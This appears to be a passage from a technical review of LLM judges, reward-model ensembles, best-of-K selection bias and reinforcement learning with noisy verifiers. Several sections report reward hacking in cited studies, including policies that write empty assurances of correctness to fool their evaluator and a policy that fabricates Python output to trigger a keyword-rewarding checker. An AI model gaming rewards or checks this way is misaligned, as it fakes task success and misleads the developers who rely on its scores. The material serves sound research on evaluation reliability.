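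Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining "errors" will be on questions with a wrong key, and every model that answers them correctly will seem to make the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), every model answered D to a science question for which the key listed B. But the GPT and Claude models also shared other confident mistakes, in a small exploratory sample. The studies use different tests and measures, so they do not show how much the correlation has changed since 2025.

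A single judge also tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

### Majority votes and the limits of pairwise correlation

The effective number of judges describes the variance of an average, but it does not determine how often a majority vote is wrong. The following two panels of three judges show this. In both, each judge is wrong on 20 of 100 answers and any two judges are both wrong on 8, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 and the effective number of judges is 2.

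| Number of answers | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Exactly one wrong | 36 | 12 |
| None wrong | 56 | 64 |
| Majority vote wrong | 8 | 24 |

Panel A's majority vote makes less than half as many mistakes as a single judge, while panel B's makes more than a single judge. A team that plans to use majority votes should measure the panel's accuracy on cases with known answers.

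Chen proves that pairwise correlations also cannot determine how often every model is wrong at once. Any method that picks one of the models' answers must fail in those cases. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but its direction suggests that pairwise correlations make large panels look safer than they are.

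### Averaging over runs, prompts and models

A team that can make nine calls per answer could repeat one prompt, vary the prompt or use nine models. Suppose a judge's error has a variance of 1, made up of four independent parts: 0.4 from error that all the judges share, 0.3 from bias specific to that judge, 0.1 from the wording of the prompt, and 0.2 from chance variation between runs. The numbers are invented, although 0.4 is close to many of the correlations above.

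| Nine calls | Errors that average out | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, same prompt | Chance variation | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2/9 = 0.82 |
| One judge, nine wordings | Chance variation and reactions to the wording | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3/9 = 0.73 |
| Nine judges, same prompt | Chance variation, and each judge's own leanings and reactions | 0.4 + 0.6/9 = 0.47 |

Using different models removes the most in this example, but it leaves whatever the models have in common. All nine of Kohli's judges tended to favour the first answer on RewardBench, so averaging their scores with the answers in one fixed order would leave a position bias. Swapping the order would remove it, even with a single judge. Likewise, if a prompt contains the wrong question, all nine judges will answer that question, and only a different prompt can help. Having judges take turns, as in *CyclicJudge*, evens out differences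 in their strictness in a benchmark average without extra calls, but each answer is still scored by only one judge.

### Using the whole distribution of verdicts

A judge model computes a probability for every score it could give, and averaging the scores, weighted by these probabilities, removes some noise without repeated calls. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with 60% probability and an 8 with 40%. The most likely score is 7 and the mean is 7.4, which the average of many runs at temperature 1 would also approach. If another answer gets a 7 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40%, its most likely score is also 7 but its mean is 6.2, so only the means show the judge's preference for the first answer.

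In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four judge models, comparing the mean of each model's judgment distribution with its most likely verdict. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, without written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy from 84% to 88%.

Breaking ties accounts for 3.7 points of this 4-point gain. The most likely scores were tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right. The mean picked the better answer in 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5) = 0.037 to the accuracy.

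The method works less well when the judge reasons in writing before giving a score, because the probabilities then depend on the one argument it wrote. For GPT-4o, reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of the scores from about 10% of the scale to 4%. To average over different arguments, a team has to run the judge several times. For the methods that gave each answer a score, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. These judges date from 2024, and current ones may differ.

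Like averaging repeated runs, taking the mean leaves the judge's biases in place.

### Ensembles of reward models

The classic experiment on ensembles of reward models is *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, each with a different random seed that determined the model's initial weights and the sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each model as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

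The 25 models were almost equally accurate on test data like their training data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But on the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining chose different candidates as the best of 16 more than half the time. These differences are errors that an ensemble can reduce.

"Helping or Herding?" compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble. When the largest reward models were used to select summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries selected by single models beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for those whose members also differed in pretraining. Members with the same pretraining share more errors, so averaging them helps less. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same labels, which may have made all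 the results look better than they were. Ensembles also did better when PaLM 2 was the evaluator, but its ratings showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

Several faults survived in policies trained on the ensembles because all the members rewarded them:

- The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format.
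- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains this result mathematically. Suppose a developer trains M reward models independently by the same recipe and optimizes a policy for their average. As M grows, the gap in quality between this policy and one optimized for the recipe's average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. If the recipe is unbiased, the second policy is the best achievable. If the recipe is biased, a larger ensemble only brings the developer's policy closer to the one that the average bias favours.

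The theory assumes that training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where r is the reward and λ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model. In the earlier example, the recipe overrates lists by 0.2 on average, and one reward model overrates them by 0.5. Suppose lists make up 8% of the starting model's answers and are no better or worse than other answers. With λ = 0.1, the single reward model would raise the share of lists to 93%. A very large ensemble, which keeps only the shared 0.2, would raise it to 39%. The paper does not test ensembles experimentally.

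Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a group of evaluators during training. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics without using the correct answers, and based the reward on how likely an evaluator was to answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer must be right.

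Averaging four evaluators (the model itself and three from other developers) made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Most of the evaluators approved of the same empty assurances. Showing a single evaluator the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts largely prevented the collapse. All the evaluators were small, so stronger ones might take longer to fail.

### Taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement

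Some developers combine reward models more cautiously than by averaging. One rule takes the lowest score, and another subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. Both lower the reward for an answer that only some of the models like. In this example, four reward models score three answers:

| | Sound answer | Answer that fools one model | Answer that fools all four |
|---|---|---|---|
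| True quality | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Scores | 6, 6, 6, 7 | 5, 5, 6, 10 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| Mean | 6.25 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Minimum | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 5.8 | 4.4 | 9 |

The mean wrongly ranks the answer that fools one model above the sound one, and both cautious rules correct this. But all three rules give the highest score to the answer that fools every model. An error that all the models share raises the minimum too, and it doesn't show up in their disagreement, so subtracting a larger multiple of the standard deviation wouldn't help. It would also penalize good answers whose scores vary between models.

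Taking the minimum also requires the reward models to score on a common scale. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between rewards, so one model could score all the answers to a prompt three points lower than the others. This would not affect which answer has the highest mean, but the minimum would always come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training their reward models to keep the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero.

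The cautious rules did not do much better than the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences, and the mean usually ranked at or near the top. The cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, perhaps because those models were noisier. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 candidate answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The minimum and a penalty for disagreement each selected a correct answer on 10.8% of the problems, and the plain mean did so on 10.0%, a difference of one problem. A test this small could miss a modest advantage.

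Disagreement among reward models may be least useful as a warning when one is most needed. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can push a policy towards answers unlike any in the preference data, where the reward models may all err in the same direction.

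## How choosing the highest score turns noise into bias

Choosing the highest of several unbiased scores produces a biased one. A noisy score can be too high or too low, but the highest of several is probably too high. This affects best-of-K selection, in which a developer generates K answers to a prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a judge scores 100 answers and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. The answers' true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the judge's scores add independent noise with a variance of 1.

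1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, so the winner's score averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55.
3. Quality and noise contribute equally to the variance, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score, or 1.77.

Half of the winner's apparent lead over an average answer is therefore error. Selection still helps, because a randomly chosen answer would have an expected quality of 0.

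| Answers (K) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for the overstatement:

overstatement = √(error variance × error's share of the score variance) × expected highest of K standard draws

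In the example, the overstatement is √(1 × 0.5) × 2.51 = 1.77. If all the answers were equally good, error would account for all the variance and the overstatement would be 2.51. The error variance must include a judge's stable reactions to particular answers, so estimating it from repeated calls alone makes the overstatement look too small.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment is 0.85 for three equally good options and noise with a standard deviation of 1. It shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. For options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54.

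In AI alignment, the same effect is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this form regressional Goodhart: "selection for an imperfect proxy necessarily also selects for noise". The paper distinguishes it from extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal.

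Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because any noisy score will sometimes pick the wrong answer, but a developer who knows the variances can correct the winner's score. In the example, Bayes' rule halves every score, which turns 3.55 into the correct 1.77 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

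The correction can change the ranking if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose answer A scores 3.0 on a single call, while answer B averages 2.6 over ten calls with independent noise. A's estimate shrinks to 3.0/2 = 1.5 but B's only to 2.6/1.1 = 2.4, so B is the better choice.

### Scoring the winner again

A simpler remedy is to score the winner again and ignore its first score. The new noise had no influence on the choice, so it averages to zero. But a bias that helped the answer win will raise the second score too.

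Suppose half of the error variance in the example comes from noise and half from a tendency to score confident answers higher. This tendency raises some scores and lowers others, and its average effect over all the answers is zero.

| Score for the winning answer | Quality | Taste for confidence | Noise | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 3.55 |
| New score from the same judge | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0 | 2.66 |
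| New score from another judge with the same taste | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0 | 2.66 |
| New score from a judge with independent errors | 1.77 | 0 | 0 | 1.77 |

Only the judge with independent errors gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality. A team that saw the drop from 3.55 to 2.66 could easily think it had fixed the problem, even though half of the overstatement remains.

Averaging many scores for each answer before choosing would remove the noise and raise the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.05. It would also raise the part of the winner's score due to confidence from 0.89 to 1.02. With less noise, choosing the highest score favours both good answers and confident ones more consistently.

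### Biases that cancel and biases that choose the winner

A bias that adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, such as a judge's general leniency, raises the winner's score but does not change which answer wins. Afrin and Shihab separate this bias from errors that vary between answers to the same prompt, which can change the winner.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to reward length because informative answers tend to be longer and better. Selecting for a high reward may then produce longer answers that are no better.

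The usual check of a judge is how well its scores correlate with trusted labels, but this correlation doesn't separate the two kinds of bias from skill at telling answers apart. If a judge gave 90 to every answer to an easy prompt and 40 to every answer to a hard one, its scores could correlate strongly with the labels, yet they would be useless for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg (2026) found a milder version of this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 after removing differences between prompts. Choosing the answer it scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best answer would have. The highest-scored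 answer was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Five judges did the same task on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
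|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation overstated how well every judge selects answers, but GPT-5.2 was still useful for selection, and newer models may be better. The reference labels are imperfect, and if they contain noise, the "perfect" selection is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because it picks the answer with the highest label. The results would then overstate the possible improvement and understate the judges' share of it.

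Landesberg also tested asking the judge to compare answers directly instead of scoring each one. With two candidates, this raised the share of possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer when the test accounted for the tokens used. Larger candidate sets therefore need their own test. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) likewise found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the correct run from a set than at comparing it with one alternative. Some loss of accuracy is expected because each extra candidate is another chance for a judging error to put a wrong answer first.

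### The square-root-of-log-K bound

Generating more answers increases the overstatement, but slowly if large errors are rare. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any offset common to all the answers, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2σ² log K)

where log is the natural logarithm and, for errors that follow a bell curve, σ² is their variance across answers. The argument takes four steps:

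1. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors, so a limit on the expected largest error, L, is enough.
2. For any positive number t, e^(tL) is at most the average of e^(t × largest error). That in turn is at most the sum, over the K answers, of the average of e^(t × error).
3. For a bell curve, each of those K averages equals e^(t²σ²/2), so e^(tL) ≤ K × e^(t²σ²/2).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives L ≤ (log K)/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 log K)/σ, where it equals √(2σ² log K).

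With 100 answers and σ² = 1, the bound is 3.03, while the actual overstatement in the first example is 1.77. With 10,000 answers, the bound rises only to 4.29. An ensemble lowers the bound to the extent that it reduces σ².

Step 3 requires the errors to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that without this condition the largest error can grow much faster, in proportion to (log K)^(1/θ). Here θ is 2 for a bell curve and less than 1 for heavy tails, where the chance of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially. With θ = 0.5, raising K from 100 answers to 10,000 multiplies this term by 4, compared with 1.41 for a bell curve.

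### When a higher score stops meaning higher quality

When errors have heavy tails, choosing the highest score can also fail to improve quality at all. Suppose an answer scores 11, either from a quality of 1 plus an error of 10 or from a quality of 0 plus an error of 11. If both qualities are equally common and errors follow a standard bell curve, a quality of 1 is about 36,000 times as likely as a quality of 0. If errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, it is only 1.4 times as likely. At a score of 100 the ratio is 1.04, so a score that high is almost no evidence of quality.

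In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze best-of-K selection when quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. As K grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the maximum if the errors follow a bell curve. It levels off below the maximum if the errors have exponential tails, and eventually falls back to that of a random answer if they have heavy tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that, among the top scores, higher scores even go with lower quality when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has.

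Developers who train a policy on a reward usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the original model's rewards have heavy tails, some policies get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no drift, so the penalty may not help.

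Such a policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward. If the original model gives these answers with probability p and the new policy with probability a, the drift is

a × log(a/p) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − p))

Suppose the original average reward is 0. Each column below describes a policy whose rare answers raise the average by at least 10.

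| Chance of a reward above t in the original model | Reward over 100, 10% of the time | Reward over 1,000, 1% of the time | Reward over 10,000, 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Exponential: e^(−t) | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Power law: 1/t³ | 1.06 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The entries are KL divergences from the original model. Under the power law, the policy can make this divergence arbitrarily small by giving rarer answers with larger rewards. If true quality has light tails, a policy with almost no divergence is almost no better than the original model, no matter how high its reward is.

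The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training that trades reward against drift would more likely increase both. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit.

Best-of-K selection avoids the severe form of the problem because it makes no answer more than K times as likely as before. With K = 100, an answer that the original model gives once in a billion tries would be chosen at most 100 times in a billion.

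### Do real reward models meet the conditions?

The reward models tested so far mostly appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model and found that they roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with extreme rewards found only modest rewards. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These tests measured the rewards, not the errors in them, and a search cannot cover every possible text.

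Zhang, Li and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign. When they trained a policy on these rewards with a KL penalty, its quality rose and then collapsed, as measured by a stronger reward model. The collapse came from the size of the largest rewards, since the transformation does not change the order of the answers and best-of-K selection would have chosen the same ones.

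Independence is harder to satisfy than light tails. Suppose there are equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and the scores of each group follow a bell curve. Correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Equal shares of both score above 2, but above 6 the wrong answers outnumber the correct ones by about 4,700 to 1. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) shows that wrong answers can dominate selection in this way despite their lower average. Gui and colleagues prove that noise that is largest for bad answers can make best-of-K selection worse than choosing at random.

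Dependence could explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that too much optimization reduced quality, even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, but note that the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

Gui and colleagues tested how often selection fails, using 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of answers by reward were at least as good as the average answer. The other six were all in code generation. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when choosing from K = 2 answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower at K = 32. With Starling 7B, generating more than one answer already reduced accuracy, and the loss reached 16.5 points. Failures therefore seem uncommon for K up to 32,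 but the test cannot rule them out for larger K, because a fault confined to the top 0.1% of answers has little effect until K approaches 1,000.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Researchers also choose among saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and often report the chosen checkpoint's score on the same test they used to choose it. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on its own set of 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.05 points, and the highest of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. The top checkpoint would therefore score about 73.8% on average, although its true accuracy is 70% like the others'.

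If all the checkpoints answer the same questions, they share some of their error, and the shared part does not affect their ranking. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the overstatement from choosing the best falls from 3.8 to 1.9 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) adds a separate term for error shared by all candidates in a round. This term averages zero if the developer selects on a fresh set of questions.

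The same paper discusses systems that test changes to a model and keep those that appear to help. Suppose a change lowers the true score by 1 point, and the noise in measuring its effect has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will appear to help 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain averages about 0.5 points. A system that tries many harmful changes could therefore accept a series of them and record steady progress.

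Choosing the most favourable judge has a similar effect. *Decision System Engineering* considers ten judges who score the same item, where the highest score wins. If one judge is perfect and the others are equally likely to be too high or too low, the perfect judge wins only when all nine others are too low, about once in 500 cases. Related problems arise when an attack on a model counts as successful if any of many tries succeeds.

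A team can remove the selection effect by testing the winning checkpoint on new questions. If questions are scarce, it can use cross-fitting, which means choosing a winner on one half of the questions, measuring that winner on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the problem for choices between treatments, finds that cross-fitting works best when the options are similar. When they differ moderately, methods that repeatedly resample the same data often have a lower mean squared error.

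## Training on a flawed reward: errors that slow learning and errors the model exploits

Unlike best-of-K selection, which leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged, training makes that model write more of whatever earned a reward. An error that affected one answer in a hundred at the start may therefore affect nearly every answer by the end, but only if it depends on something the model can control. Random errors do not, and they mostly slow learning down. An exploitable error is a systematic reward error that the model can learn to trigger, and it can stop learning early or destroy skills the model already had.

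### Why random flips slow learning

Developers often train models on mathematics and programming with a verifier that gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. It then calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

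Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when the verifier's marks flip at random. A good answer earns 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, and a bad answer earns 1 only if the verifier wrongly accepts it. The gap between their average rewards is therefore

(1 − false-negative rate) − false-positive rate = J

which is Youden's index. With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, good answers earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.2, so the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. Subtracting the group's average removes the reward that good and bad answers have in common, and only the gap drives learning.

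Let p be the share of good answers to a question and s the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

speed at which p changes ∝ (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the policy learns only from contrasts between good and bad answers, and the other because an update barely changes a probability close to 0 or 1. The remaining factor, J/s, contains the effect of the verifier's errors. If half the answers are good, the policy learns about 70% as fast with the verifier in the example as it would with a perfect one.

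If J is positive, the share of good answers rises towards 1. If J is 0, the rewards carry no information and the policy only drifts. If J is negative, bad answers receive higher rewards than good ones and training makes the model worse.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They flipped the programs' test results at chosen rates and repeated each run five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first try.

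| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 is steeper than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues note that the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit, which may have pushed the real J lower.

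False positives harm learning more than false negatives at the same J, possibly because of the standard deviation s in the formula. When most answers are bad, false positives add many undeserved rewards, which increases s and shrinks every advantage. For groups of eight answers, as in this experiment, with 13% of them good, the average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by about 2.3 with a perfect verifier, 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.6 with the false positives. By the same formula, false negatives should do more harm once more than half the answers are good.

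The theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that noise with a positive J changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The experiment is consistent with this but does not establish it, because every noisy run was still below the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 updates. The prediction also assumes no penalty for drifting from the original model. With such a penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the original model. Noise weakens the pull of the reward, so it also lowers the final accuracy.

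### How much random noise training tolerates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and is the best overview of the evidence. In one experiment it describes, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. Although J was only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When the rewards for 50% of the questions were reversed, which makes J 0, training did not improve the model.

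In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning, not a collapse. Tolerance for noise evidently depends on the model as well as on the verifier.

The effect also depends on how the flips are distributed. In another study in the review, flipping whole groups of answers at rates of up to 15% left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping 10% of individual answers led to a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a third study, random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study trained for a fixed time with a drift penalty but without clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training setup may account for part of the loss.

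Improvements on MATH-500 need some caution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, gained 21.4 points on it from completely random rewards, against 29.1 from correct ones. In theory, random rewards should produce no systematic gain, because J is 0. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse from random rewards, and researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Lv and colleagues' result seems less exposed to this problem, because the gain disappeared when the rewards became uninformative.

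### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

These experiments flipped marks without regard to what an answer contained. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors that depend on the content. They chose a task that a program can check perfectly, sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and then made the checker wrong in specific ways:

- Random errors flip the mark for 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or of correct ones.
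- Format errors reject correct answers that contain \[, the code that opens a displayed formula, or else reject those that lack it.
- Near-miss errors accept a wrong result if it is close enough to the right one, for example within 10%.
- Keyword errors accept any answer that contains a certain word, either "Certainly" or "python".

They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, each using 64 new questions with four answers per question. The perfect checker ran alongside to record the true accuracy. The table gives the accuracy after training, measured on 500 fresh questions.

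| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers containing \[ | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts results within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
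| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and format errors caused a delay. With format errors, the policy first stopped using the rejected format, then learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker. A delay can still hurt performance when training time is limited, as when OLMo3 lost 13.5 points under random false negatives.

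Near-miss errors caused a plateau. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every answer. If all four answers in a group earn a reward of 1, none is above average, so every advantage is 0 and the policy stops learning. The policy keeps the accuracy it has gained by then, because producing a nearly correct sum takes much the same skill as producing a correct one.

The two keywords had very different effects. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then mostly did the sum properly, so training ended in a plateau. With "python", it wrote Python-like code, made up the code's output, and gave that number as the result. The verifier rewarded this every time, and the policy lost almost all its ability to do the sums.

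### Which triggers cause a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They calculate each answer's advantage from the perfect checker's marks and average it over the answers that contain the trigger:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of answers containing the trigger

Suppose two of four answers to a question are correct, so the correct ones have a true advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. The trigger's conditional advantage is 1 if it appears only in the two correct answers, 0 if it appears in one correct and one wrong answer, and −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones. Conditional advantage therefore measures whether the behaviour that comes with a trigger occurs with right or wrong answers before anyone rewards that behaviour.

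The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training, since a policy can't learn from a reward it never receives. To test both factors, the researchers trained 51 models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
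| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases tend to appear in sound reasoning. Rewarding them caused learning to plateau, because the policy could earn the full reward without improving further. "Let me verify" tended to appear with wrong answers and was fairly rare, so training favored correct answers without it and the phrase disappeared. "Reason step by" was equally unhelpful but more than twice as common. That phrase comes from the prompt's instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over without giving an answer.

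An appendix to the paper tests triggers that work only some of the time. When "python" earned an undeserved reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but did not end in complete collapse. Qwen3's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. When the trigger worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

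Egashira and colleagues report this result without explaining it. Gupta and Joshi attribute it to a conditional advantage that is too low, but that cannot be right under the definition above, which uses only the true marks and so does not depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is the difference in rewards. A trigger that always works earns 1, which honest arithmetic can at best equal. A trigger that works half the time earns about 0.5, while honest arithmetic eventually earns about 0.9. Early in training, the trigger that works half the time earns more, since only about 20% of honest answers are correct. The explanation therefore requires accuracy to rise before the trigger becomes common, and nobody has tested whether this happens.

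### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

A developer who ranked these verifiers by J before training would have put them in the wrong order. "Python" was rare in the models' early answers, so the verifier that rewarded it had a low false-positive rate and a J close to 1, but training with it still ended in collapse. The verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of 0.5, and Qwen3 lost only 3.4 points when trained with it.

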